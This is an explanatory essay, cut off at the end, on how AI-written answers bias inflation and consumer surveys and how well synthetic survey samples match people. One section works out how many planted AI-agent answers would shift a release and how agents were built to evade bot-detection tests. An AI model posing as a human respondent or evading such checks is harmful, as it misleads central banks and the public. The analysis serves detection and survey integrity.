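AI answers show up in the headline figure when they shift the median, but not when they are close to the households' own median. The second case may be more likely, because a chatbot asked about inflation some years ahead will probably name a figure near the central bank's target.

*Euro zone inflation perceptions soar as expectations for income growth plunge* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the median euro area consumer in October 2026 expected 2.5% inflation five years ahead, for the third month running. In an illustrative distribution with that median, a quarter of households expect less than 1%, a quarter between 1% and 2.5%, a quarter between 2.5% and 5%, and a quarter more than 5%. Disagreement, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles, is 4 points. If a share e of the sample is AI answers between 2% and 3%, half on either side of 2.5%,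 the median doesn't move. The quartiles of the mixed sample are the human percentiles 0.25 / (1 − e) and 1 − 0.25 / (1 − e), which move toward the median as e grows. Disagreement falls to 3.8 points with a 5% AI share, 3.6 with 10% and 3.0 with 20%.

An economist looking at that series would see a steady median and gradually falling disagreement, which is very good news about expectations. This pattern is common. In November 2025 the New York Fed reported steady medians and lower disagreement at all three horizons. There is no reason to blame AI for that, since disagreement often rises and falls, but AI answers would have produced the same pattern.

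In *How Anchored Are Short-Run Inflation Expectations Today?* (2026), Cline and Rich of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland combine what the median and the spread measure into one number. They square the gap between each respondent's forecast and the central bank's target, then average the squares over all respondents. A higher number means weaker anchoring. The average equals the squared gap between the mean forecast and the target, which they call misalignment, plus the average squared distance of individual forecasts from the mean, which is disagreement.

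An AI answer exactly at the target adds nothing to this sum but still counts as a respondent. The published figure is therefore 1 − e times the true one, where e is the AI share, regardless of what households forecast. For example, with a target of 2%, a mean forecast of 5% and a standard deviation of 6 points, misalignment is 9 and disagreement is 36, for a total of 45. With a 5% AI share, misalignment falls to 8.1 and disagreement to 34.6, and the total falls by exactly 5% to 42.75.

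Cline and Rich found that anchoring among Michigan's respondents was worse in 2025 than in the late 1970s. A 5% understatement would not have hidden a deterioration that large. The distortion matters more in calmer times, when officials are looking for slow improvement. *The Reanchoring of US Firms' Inflation Expectations* (2026), also from the Cleveland Fed, applies a similar measure to companies and finds that their anchoring has strengthened significantly since 2022. Lower inflation is enough to explain this, but anyone interpreting the next such improvement will need to know how many of the responses were written by AI.

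AI answers also thin the tails of the distribution. During the inflation surge, the share of SCE households expecting deflation three years out rose from 9.5% in April 2021 to about 26% in August 2022. Armantier, Koşar and colleagues showed that these answers had reasons behind them, though they looked like confusion. The people expecting deflation were the most optimistic about the economy, and households in general thought that sudden rises in particular prices tend to reverse. A model would be unlikely to forecast falling prices with inflation at 9%. If 10% of the panel had answered through one, the 26% would have been about 23%. Any other minority view that models don't express would be understated in the same way. Rilla and colleagues list this loss of individual differences among the main dangers of AI answers in research.

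### Up, same and down

A diffusion index behaves like a mean. If a share e of the answers comes from AI, the published index is (1 − e) × D + e × D_A, where D is the index for people's answers alone and D_A is the index for AI answers alone. A model that always picks "same" has an index of 50, so it moves the published figure towards 50 but never past it. A 5% share of AI answers saying "same" would turn the index of 52.5 from the Conference Board's February question on incomes into 52.4.

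Models that lean one way are worse. For illustration, take 100 firms of which 30 expect higher sales, 36 the same and 34 lower. The index is 30 + 18 = 48, a mild contraction. Suppose some of the replies come from models that read the firm's recent, healthy sales and answer "up" half the time and "same" the other half, for an index of 75. The published index reaches 50 when

e = (50 − 48) / (75 − 48) = 7.4%.

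Above that share, the survey shows growth. A two-point error is not large for a diffusion index, but forecasters and newspapers treat 50 as the line between expansion and contraction, and the index is usually close to 50 when the economy is at a turning point.

### Many respondents, one model

The usual cure for noisy data is more of it. This works because people's mistakes are partly independent: one household overstates inflation, another understates it, and in a large sample most of this cancels. Fifty people whose forecasts each miss by about 2 points, some high and some low, would typically shift the average of a 1,000-person survey by 0.014 points between them. Fifty people who copy the same answer from the same chatbot, also 2 points out, shift it by 0.1, seven times as much. (Both figures are illustrations.)

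Households make shared mistakes too, of course, but those belong to the beliefs that the survey is meant to pick up.

If 5% of respondents are AI and their forecasts average 2 points too low, the published mean is biased by 0.1 points whatever the sample size. If households' forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier illustration, the 95% margin of error on the mean is about 0.37 points with 1,000 respondents, 0.12 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. The bias is well within the margin of error in the smallest survey, but in the largest the true figure lies well outside it, so the extra interviews make a wrong figure look more precise. The standard error is smaller than the bias above 3,600 respondents, so in the ECB's survey of 19,000 people a month, the bias would be a larger worry than sampling error.

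Giving the model varied personas produces varied answers to some questions but not others. Westwood's 300 personas differed plausibly in their rents, their family sizes and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. But on a standard scale measuring the wish to see society thrown into chaos, they averaged 1.14 out of 7, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, whatever their age, income or party. The model never agreed with two of the items, which Westwood attributes to its safety training. Nobody knows in advance which economic questions would get varied answers and which would get nearly uniform ones. Expected inflation looks like a candidate for uniform answers, since every major model was trained on the same central bank websites.

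Shared errors also change together. When an AI company replaces the model behind its chatbot, everyone who relies on it starts getting the new model's answers in the same week. If the old model tended to answer 2% and the new one 3%, a 5% AI share adds 0.05 points to the mean. That jump is tiny, but it would reach every survey at once, and an economist who saw several surveys rise in the same month would normally take the agreement as confirmation that the rise was real.

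### A trend with no change of opinion

A constant AI share does fairly little harm to estimates of change. The bias is in both last month's figure and this month's, so it mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The measured change is still somewhat too small, because only the human share of the sample, 1 − e, reacts to the news.

A rising share of AI answers, by contrast, changes the published mean even if H and A stay the same. When the share goes from e₁ to e₂, the mean changes by (e₂ − e₁) × (A − H). The earlier table gives the size of the effect on the median. Suppose households' median stays at 3.9% for two years while the share of AI answers at 3% rises steadily from zero to 10%. The published median falls from 3.9% to 3.34%. That is a little over 0.02 points a month, far too little to see in any single release, but after two years it adds up to more than half a point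 of apparent progress towards the target, even though no household has changed its mind.

A false trend can also cancel a true one. If every household in the same illustration raised its forecast by half a point over those two years, the true median would rise to 4.4%, but the published figure would end at 3.84%. It would look flat or slightly lower, even though expected inflation had risen by more than it did in September 2026.

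The trend can also go upwards. If inflation were 1% and models still answered 2% or 3%, growing use of AI would make expectations appear to rise. In both cases the published figure moves towards the models' answers.

The survey body could easily subtract the bias if it knew e and A. It can estimate A by putting its own questionnaire to the popular chatbots each month, which costs almost nothing. The share e is harder to estimate, because it is hard to tell from a typed "3" whether a person or a model chose it. But with a range for e, the survey body could publish a range for its figure. If the bank thought that between 0 and 5% of answers came from a model that answered 3%, then by the table a published 3.64% would correspond to a true median between 3.64% and 3.9%.

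### What a rotating panel can reveal

Roughly 100 people join the SCE each month and as many leave, so the median can fall because the same people lower their forecasts or because people with lower forecasts replace people with higher ones. Staff can separate the two effects by looking only at people who answered in both months.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 newcomers are AI agents answering 3%, and that no earlier members were AI agents. After a year the whole panel has turned over and the AI share is 10%, so the median has dropped by 0.56 points. No individual member has lowered a forecast, so the whole drop comes from replacing members. That is suspicious, because news that lowered expectations would also have lowered the forecasts of people already on the panel.

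The real comparison is harder because members' forecasts drift down anyway as they get used to the survey. Gautier and Montornès found this in the ECB's panel. Newcomers' higher forecasts normally offset the drift, so the useful signal is whether the gap between newcomers and long-standing members shrinks from one intake to the next. With the illustrative distribution, the median of a hundred newcomers has a standard error of about half a point, so the New York Fed would need to pool about a year of intakes before it could measure the gap reliably.

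Members who start using a chatbot partway through a panel survey produce a different pattern. When petrol gets cheaper, a household that expected 8% inflation might lower its answer to 7%, and one that expected 4% might lower it to 3%. Two members who have started copying from a chatbot would both move to 3%, so the size of each revision depends on how far the previous answer was from 3%, and their answers hardly change the next month. A survey body could look for members whose answers varied for months and then settled on one figure, particularly if several settled on the same one. Some of those people will be bored and typing last month's number. Removing them would repeat the mistakes of overzealous screening, but a running count would be useful.

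Outsiders can attempt this test for the euro area. The ECB's survey files contain an identifier for each respondent, the survey round number, the typed forecasts and the probabilities people assign to ranges of inflation, according to the survey's microdata guide (ECB 2025). The ECB releases the files quarterly, so the test would run some months after the headline figures. The Michigan survey interviews people at most twice, so it provides much less data for such a test.

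### Somebody doing it on purpose

Careless contamination takes its direction from the model. A manipulator chooses the direction, the month and the question.

Westwood's paper contains the best-known estimate of how few planted answers it might take to change a poll's result. He took seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents each, and calculated that 10 to 52 added answers for the trailing candidate, depending on the poll, would have put that candidate ahead. A lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. He then simulated ten polls in which an attacker reached only five. Fewer than 30 planted answers out of 1,500 in each of those five made a narrow lead in the ten-poll average look like a tie, and none of the five stood out as unusual.

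A few AI answers can reverse a narrow lead in a poll. A candidate who leads by one point among 1,600 respondents is 16 people ahead, so 17 planted answers for the other candidate would reverse the order. Rothschild and colleagues dispute whether that many agents could get onto a panel unnoticed.

Counting the planted answers needed to change a result carries over best to economic questions whose results point up or down. In the Conference Board's February figures, consumers who expected higher incomes outnumbered those who expected lower ones by 5 points. Among about 3,000 respondents, that is 150 people, so adding 150 planted answers of "lower" would erase the lead, ignoring weights. In a survey of 1,000 firms, adding 40 planted answers of "up" would raise an index of 48 to 50, the level at which "up" and "down" answers balance.

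It carries over less well to the headline inflation figure, which has no threshold to cross. Going by the illustrative distribution, an attacker would need about 56 answers above the median to reproduce the September rise of 0.3 points in a survey of 1,000 households, and about 24 in Michigan's early reading, which has about 420 interviews. The median limits the effect of extreme answers, because an answer of 40% inflation moves it no more than an answer of 8%. With a plain mean, 56 answers of 40% would add nearly two points. Questions about the chance of losing a job have no such protection beyond their upper limit of 100. If 5% of respondents answered 100, a mean of 13.8% would rise to 18.1%, which would look like the start of a recession. Those answers would be very easy to spot, so a patient attacker would plant answers of 40 or 50 instead.

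The comparison mostly fails because planted answers are hard to get into a survey. Random invitations by post keep nearly all of them out, and even an opt-in panel is harder to get into than it sounds. If Toluna drew the Conference Board's 3,000 respondents purely at random from its 36 million members, an attacker would need 1.8 million accounts to expect 150 in the sample. The real number must be far lower, because many members live in other countries or ignore their invitations, while an AI agent would answer every one. It would still be well above 150.

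An attacker would find it harder to evade detection than to cover the cost. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could evade their tests. Only one agent succeeded, and its designer knew all the tests beforehand. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for people, and each run cost $6.23 for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that nobody could earn a living that way. But a trader with a position on the next release would want to profit from that position, and 56 runs would cost only about $350.

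An attacker would also have to sustain the effect. An election poll only has to be wrong once, shortly before the vote, but a false jump in expected inflation reverses the next month unless the attacker keeps every account answering, which gives the panel company more time to catch them. A one-off surprise is therefore the more plausible aim, and a jump of 0.3 points is well within the Michigan survey's normal monthly variation.

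## How synthetic samples are made and how well they match people

Because people have become expensive to reach, some researchers and companies deliberately generate the AI answers that other survey bodies try to keep out. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Gallup announced in 2026 that it had begun researching whether simulated respondents could work for its business.

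### Building a sample from census records

Morris and colleagues published their report through Verasight, which sells interviews with human panel members and would lose business if synthetic ones worked. Their conclusions therefore deserve some caution, but the team tried to build the strongest synthetic sample it could and describes each step.

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the public file of the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each persona therefore starts with a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and area.
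2. The census doesn't ask about politics. The team used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to estimate how party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits vary with those traits, and gave each persona a plausible set.
3. They gave each profile to a model, GPT-5.4, with 16 questions. The model had to state a probability for every possible answer, for example 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know.
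4. They weighted the personas as a pollster weights people, so that the sample matched the census on demographics and the earlier interviews on politics.

If persona i has weight wᵢ and gives answer k the probability pᵢ(k), the published share for that answer is

P(k) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(k) / Σ wᵢ.

Asking the model for probabilities keeps a synthetic poll from overstating agreement. If 1,000 similar personas are each 65% likely to approve of the president and the model always gives the most likely answer, the poll will show 100% approval. Averaging the probabilities gives 65%.

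The method still requires interviewing people, and Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 interviews in the second step would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's own panel.

### Twins, fine-tuned models and free text

A digital twin is prompted with one real person's earlier answers instead of a census profile. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built twins from participants' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics. Each participant spent almost two and a half hours answering, and the team put all of the answers, about 128,000 characters per person, in the prompt.

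Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. The developer continues training the model on a large set of real survey answers so that it learns how people respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. This brought the model's predictions 36% closer to the human answers in studies it had never seen. Morris and colleagues object to using fine-tuning for news, because fine-tuning a model on a new event requires surveying people about the event first.

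A third variant changes how the model answers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) wanted ratings from 1 to 5 for how likely a shopper was to buy a product. They let the model reply in a sentence or two, then converted the reply and five reference statements, one for each rating, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used these to measure how similar the reply was to each statement. A reply such as "I'd probably give it a try" would be most similar to the statement for 4 and somewhat similar to those for 3 and 5, so it counts as a spread of ratings centred on 4.

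### What has to match

Fidelity, the match between synthetic and human answers, has several parts, and a sample can get some right and others badly wrong. Suppose half of all households rent and expect 6% inflation, while the other half own their homes and expect 2%.

| Illustration | Renters | Owners | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Synthetic sample A | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
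| Synthetic sample B | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

Both synthetic samples have the right average. Sample A has too little spread, so a central bank looking at it would conclude that expectations were settled. Sample B also has the right spread and would pass any check on the headline figures, but it has the two groups the wrong way round.

A synthetic sample can match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still get the links between answers wrong. Suppose the same half of households, the renters, expects high inflation and plans to buy a car early. A synthetic sample could have half its households give each answer but assign the two answers independently, so that only a quarter gave both. An economist using that sample would find no connection between expected inflation and spending plans.

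A synthetic sample also has to change when public opinion changes. How many of these requirements matter depends on what the sample is for. A company choosing between two toothpastes can accept a wrong average if the better one still ranks first, but a central bank that publishes medians, disagreement and monthly changes needs a sample that meets most of the requirements.

### The first claims and the first doubts

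The idea took off with a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study and asked it to answer as those people. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 on a measure designed for yes-or-no data, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). Argyle and colleagues called this "algorithmic fidelity". Around the same time, the economist John Horton found that models roughly reproduced the results of several classic economic experiments, including one on hiring and the minimum wage.

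Predicting votes in the election test was relatively easy because a person's party and ideology largely determine how they vote in the United States. Anyone given those facts could do well without simulating voters.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) starts its account of the early doubts about synthetic samples with a 2024 paper by Bisbee and colleagues. They had ChatGPT pose as participants in the same election study and rate groups such as Democrats and immigrants from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the ratings varied too little, and small changes to the prompt affected them. The results also changed between April and July 2023, after OpenAI updated the model, even though the wording of the prompt stayed the same. In the synthetic data, 48% of the relationships between ratings and traits such as age, party and income differed significantly from those in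 the human data.

Those models are long obsolete, so it would be unfair to judge the method by them. Newer evidence is more favourable in places but shows many of the same faults.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight's 2026 sample missed by 6.6 percentage points on average across the 16 questions. It missed by only 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 on which party people would back for Congress, about as far off as a second poll of 1,000 people would be. The largest miss, 12.8 points, was on whether people had heard about recent American military action in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training ended. The sample was also 11 points out on the federal budget. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how well people's politics predict their answers. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, and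 models have learned the pattern from thousands of published polls. An earlier Verasight test put 52 questions on health, education, technology and other subjects, most of them not political, to an older model and missed by 14.5 points on average.

Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The personas share errors, so a larger sample doesn't cancel them out. The same is true when many real respondents copy the same chatbot.

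The method's errors come partly from the personas and partly from the model, and Verasight seems to understate the model's share. Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to guessing people's politics and the other 3.0 to GPT-5.4, which assumes that the two errors add. If they are independent, their squares roughly add instead, and the model's error would be √(6.6² − 3.6²), or about 5.5 points.

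Election estimates can be checked against the actual result, so the tester's commercial interests are less of a worry. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages from the same day across 14 races. On a measure that counts large misses more heavily, the synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. The polls weren't good either, so their advantage was real but modest, and elections are a subject that suits the models.

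Pew Research Center has no samples to sell, though it has invested heavily in its own panel of people. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), its test of digital twins published in September 2026, found that they estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The study also covers topical questions, where Verasight's sample did worst, and how results change with the choice of AI model, a complication that human polls don't have. Two survey bodies could ask the same questions of the same personas and publish different figures because they used different models.

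How much a persona contributes also varies from question to question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a test on the European Social Survey in which adding the country's name to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03, essentially no relationship, to 0.52, which still leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

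### Too many threes

Maier and colleagues first asked the models for ratings directly. The models' ratings were mostly 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, while most of the real shoppers had chosen 4 or 5. To score the match, the researchers calculated the share of answers at or below each rating, found the rating where the human and synthetic shares differed most, and subtracted that gap from 1. A perfect match scores 1. If every model answer is 3 and only 20% of people choose 3 or less, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. The direct ratings scored 0.26 with GPT-4o and 0.39 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

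*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls this narrowing "variance collapse". A model that always gives the likeliest answer for a persona will produce it automatically, and the training that makes models polite and harmless may narrow their answers further. The way researchers score simulations can hide the problem, or even reward it. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

1 − (average distance between a twin's answer and its human's) / (length of the scale).

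AI "twins" of real people scored 0.748 across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, where 1 is a perfect match and random answers scored 0.629. If people's answers were spread evenly across a scale, a twin that always chose the midpoint would be a quarter of the scale away on average and would score 0.75. Twins given only a person's demographics did about as well as those given all 500 of the person's answers. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers were less spread out than the people's.

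Some studies divide a simulation's accuracy by people's consistency when they answer the same question twice. This makes sense in principle, since nobody can predict a person better than that person does, but it also makes weak results look strong. Peng and colleagues report a consistency of 0.817, so on this relative scale their twins would score 92% and random answers would score 77%.

Maier and colleagues' free-text method corrected the spread of answers and raised the similarity score to 0.88 with GPT-4o across 57 surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 human answers in all. It also ranked the products well, reaching 90% of a ceiling that the team estimated by repeatedly splitting each human survey in half and correlating the product scores from the two halves. This is impressive because the average rating hardly differed between surveys (mean 4.0, standard deviation 0.1), which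 made the products hard to rank. A conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys reached only 65%. The team works for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and the product ideas came from a company with an interest in cheaper consumer research, but the comparison with real shoppers looks sound.

In an extra experiment, they left the demographic traits out of the prompt and ran the free-text method with Gemini again. The spread of ratings matched people's even better, at 0.91, but the score for ranking the products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. So a realistic spread doesn't show that the method has captured differences between people, because here it had no demographic differences to simulate. Much of the spread probably comes from converting each reply into a range of ratings. A central bank that used this method on its own questions could get a believable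 level of disagreement that didn't reflect real disagreement among households.

### Groups and the people in them

Errors within groups can cancel out in the total. Verasight's synthetic sample was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It made each party look too evenly divided. Pew's chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports nearly the opposite problem, with synthetic respondents exaggerating the differences between demographic groups and making some opinions look almost universal.

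The two results can both be right. Verasight guessed its personas' party statistically, so some of its "Republicans" will have had the age, income and neighbourhood of a typical Democrat, and such mixed profiles would plausibly produce less partisan answers. Pew based its twins on profiles of real people. Whatever the reason, a survey body can't correct its subgroup figures with a general rule such as moving the groups closer together, because that would have made Verasight's sample less accurate.

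The quality also varies by group in ways that are hard to predict. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore where simulation worked better for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas and much worse for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Those groups are probably also easier for human interviewers to reach, so simulation seems to do worst for the people survey bodies would most like help reaching.

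Twins match individual people only weakly. Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with their twins' answers on each of 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged 0.197 and was positive for 157 outcomes, so the twins captured some of the differences between people. The 500 answers improved the correlation. On one measure of how little control people felt they had, it was 0.105 for twins given only demographics and 0.555 for full twins, though accuracy barely changed. A standard prediction method would have needed about 180 people's answers to a new question to match the twins' correlation, so the twins save some work for a researcher who wants to know how individuals differ.

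The twins save much less when the goal is to estimate averages. Their mean answer was, on average, 0.35 standard deviations away from the human mean. A random sample of n people typically misses by about 1/√n standard deviations, so a whole panel of twins estimated the public's average about as well as eight randomly chosen people would, which Peng and colleagues round to ten. The humans in these studies came from Prolific, but AI-assisted submissions are probably too rare there to affect the comparison much.

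*Science Advances* published the final version of the study in September 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's press release, lists the distortions that Peng and colleagues identified. The twins stayed too close to a generic persona, answered as stereotypes and represented educated people best. They were also more rational than people and more optimistic about human behaviour and technology. These last two distortions matter for economics. Household surveys are partly meant to show how people who aren't economists think, and answers that are too well informed would not show that.

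Other teams have done better with richer material. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports that twins based on two-hour interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as well as people matched their own. The simulations in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) agreed with their participants 70% to 73% of the time, more than they agreed with the underlying model. Peng and colleagues caution that the interview study also calculated its correlations differently, across many questions for one person. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers that are popular with everybody. Still, it would be rash to treat a correlation of 0.2 as the best that twins can do.

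Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested the links between answers. They treated each person's replies to 100 questions as a single point and looked for the most similar synthetic respondent to every real one. The distance between two respondents is their average difference across the questions. Let d(H→G) be the distance within which 95% of the humans H have a synthetic counterpart in the generated group G, and d(H→H) the same distance when the counterpart is another human. The coverage gap is

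RCG = d(H→G) / d(H→H).

A value of 1 means that the synthetic respondents resemble real people as closely as other real people do, and a higher value means that some real people have nobody like them in the synthetic sample. On two American surveys, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Kumagae and Kaneko compared them with a simple program that picks each answer at random, in the same proportions as people did, ignoring the other 99 answers. This applies the earlier car-buying example to a whole questionnaire. The program scored 1.16 and 1.25 on the two surveys, better than every model. A program that also copied how pairs of answers go together did better still, at 1.04 and 1.09.

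The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since both programs used the real answers and the models did not have them. Most of the models were also small. With a larger model or more reasoning, some matched the random program or did slightly better, but none beat the program that used information about pairs. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers so that every question had the right proportions, the gap shrank but remained. Some models produced too many typical people, and others produced combinations of views that few or no real respondents held.

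### The same survey three weeks running

A company selling synthetic samples will probably offer to repeat a survey to show that the answers stay the same. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises an experiment by Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr that examined how much this proves. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples from Prolific and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

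When a model generated a whole batch of respondents in one prompt, the samples passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. Samples from the best method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, passed 86%, almost the same as the 87% for human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 50% in nearly all the synthetic conditions. Broad preferences repeated well, while opinions of particular products and the relationships between questions were much less stable.

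Jahn and colleagues' result weakens the case for trusting a synthetic survey because its results repeat. When a human survey gives the same result twice, two separate samples of people have expressed the same views, which is evidence about the population. Repeating a synthetic survey uses the same model again, so it doesn't provide the same evidence. Three weeks of stable results also don't show whether a synthetic sample would register a real change, because opinion on plant-based meat presumably didn't move much in that time.

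### Predicting experiments

The strongest evidence in favour of simulation comes from experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. In each experiment, some people had read a message or scenario and others had read something else. The researchers had GPT-4 play both groups and took the difference between their average responses. These predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as people's forecasts did. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies were published, so it can't have relied on memory alone. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, praised the predictions but warned that predicting people's responses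 isn't the same as understanding people.

This seems hard to square with twins that place the average no better than ten people could. The explanation is mostly subtraction. Suppose the true support for a policy is C among people who read nothing and T among those who read an argument for it, and the model is wrong by the same amount b in both cases. The predicted effect is

(T + b) − (C + b) = T − C,

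and the error disappears. Imagine that real support rises from 40% to 46%, and the model predicts a rise from 60% to 69%. It has the direction right and makes the effect half as big again as it should be, and it is at least 20 points wrong about what the public thinks. Correlation overlooks even the exaggeration. If every predicted effect were one and a half times too large, the figure of 0.85 wouldn't change at all. (Models do tend to overestimate effects, as Peng and colleagues note.) A researcher choosing which of ten messages to test on people can get a lot of value from such predictions.

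Synthetic respondents are less suited to tracking monthly changes in expectations than to simulating experiments. In an experiment, the researcher gives the model the text that is supposed to change people's minds. A monthly survey has no such text, so someone would have to choose which of the month's news to give the model. A constant error would cancel out of a monthly change, as it would in an experiment, but the error stays constant only if the model does. Bisbee and colleagues found in the summer of 2023 that a model can change.

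Morris and colleagues tried supplying live news, and it didn't improve the answers. Answers about recent events did improve when the model researched the topic, estimated how the whole country would answer, and then moved the personas partway towards that estimate. This presumably works best when somebody has already polled the public.

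## Synthetic samples of economic expectations

Economists have tried synthetic samples on the surveys that central banks follow, mostly to simulate households' inflation expectations. This is harder than simulating an election poll, because someone's party and past vote nearly determine whether they approve of the president, but no short list of traits does the same for the inflation they expect. In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), of the Bank of England, found that income, housing, age, class, education, region and sex together explained only 3% of the variation in year-ahead expectations in the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey for February 2023. A model given only these traits has to draw on other information to reproduce the remaining variation.

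### An inflation experiment for $40

The most favourable evidence comes from *LLM Survey Framework* (Wu, Xi and Xie, 2025), which used GPT-4.1 to repeat an experiment that Weber and others had run on American households in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. Each household forecast inflation for the next year, read either nothing or one piece of information (the latest inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's 2% target or the Fed's own forecast), and forecast again. GPT-4.1 played 200 personas, each with the age, sex, marital status, education, income and state of a real respondent to the Survey of Consumer Expectations. The prompt gave the date of the wave and told the model to ignore later events and to explain its reasoning before giving a number.

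Both teams measured how much the information mattered by how closely the second forecast followed the first. In this relationship, β is the slope for households that read nothing, and γ is the change in the slope for households that read something. The ratio γ/β is 0 if people ignore the information and −1 if they drop their earlier view entirely. For example, if the slope is 0.8 without information and 0.2 with it, γ is −0.6 and the ratio is −0.75.

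Weber and others had found that information changes people's expectations a lot when inflation is low and very little when it is high, probably because by then they are already watching prices. The simulated households followed the same pattern, responding strongly in 2018 and 2019, less from 2021, and hardly at all by late 2022. In the table, a high correlation with inflation means that the ratio rose towards 0 as inflation rose.

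| Information given | Waves | Correlation with inflation, people | Correlation with inflation, GPT-4.1 | Correlation between people and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation rate | 10 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Fed's 2% target | 7 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Fed's forecast | 6 | 0.13 | 0.85 | −0.24 |

The correlations in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because with so few waves even a fairly large correlation could arise by chance. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 for ten waves, 0.75 for seven and 0.81 for six, and none of the three does. GPT-4.1 reproduced the general pattern, but the experiment can't show that it tracked people's expectations from one wave to the next.

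Wu and colleagues think the human results follow inflation less closely because human surveys contain more sampling noise. That seems doubtful, because the human experiment had 15,000 to 20,000 respondents in a typical wave. Goldfayn Frank (2026), who discussed the paper at the European Central Bank, asked how noise would explain the result for the Fed's target, where the human correlation was higher than the simulated one. The simulation is also noisy. In slides from March 2026, Wu and colleagues report that the correlation of 0.92 in the first row fell to 0.52 when they drew a fresh set of 200 personas.

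The personas' forecasts were also too low. A line fitted to their first forecasts against the SCE's medians has a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −0.86. The slope is close to 1, so the simulated median rose and fell about as much as the real one. But when the real median was 3%, the fitted simulated median was about 2.3%. That gap of 0.7 percentage points is more than twice the monthly rise that made headlines in September 2026.

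A persona's two answers cost about 0.6 cents, compared with $1 to $5 for a person on a standard survey platform. The ten waves contain 33 groups of 200 personas, counting the groups that read nothing, and these 6,600 interviews cost about $40. Wu and colleagues estimate that doing the same with people would cost $150,000 to $1 million.

At that price they could also run the experiment for years when nobody had run it on people. They ran more than 50 waves going back to 1990, quarterly around the financial crisis and the post-pandemic inflation surge and yearly otherwise. The personas' average forecast had a correlation of 0.84 with the Michigan survey's. Responses to the latest inflation rate still weakened as inflation rose (a correlation of 0.61), but responses to the 2% target hardly followed inflation (0.18). They also questioned the same personas every month after the experiment and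 found that the effect of the information had halved after three months and vanished within a year. Human experiments agree with this at the few horizons they cover. Most of the new results, though, have no human experiment to compare them with, so readers have to take them on trust.

Central banks might find it useful to test messages on simulated households. In *Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*, Utama, Andina and Oktavia had GPT-4 play 5,400 Indonesian household personas to see how different kinds of information change their inflation expectations for the year ahead. As in other simulated experiments, a constant error would cancel out when treatments are compared, but only if the model reacts to the information, and some models don't.

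### Thousands of personas, one opinion

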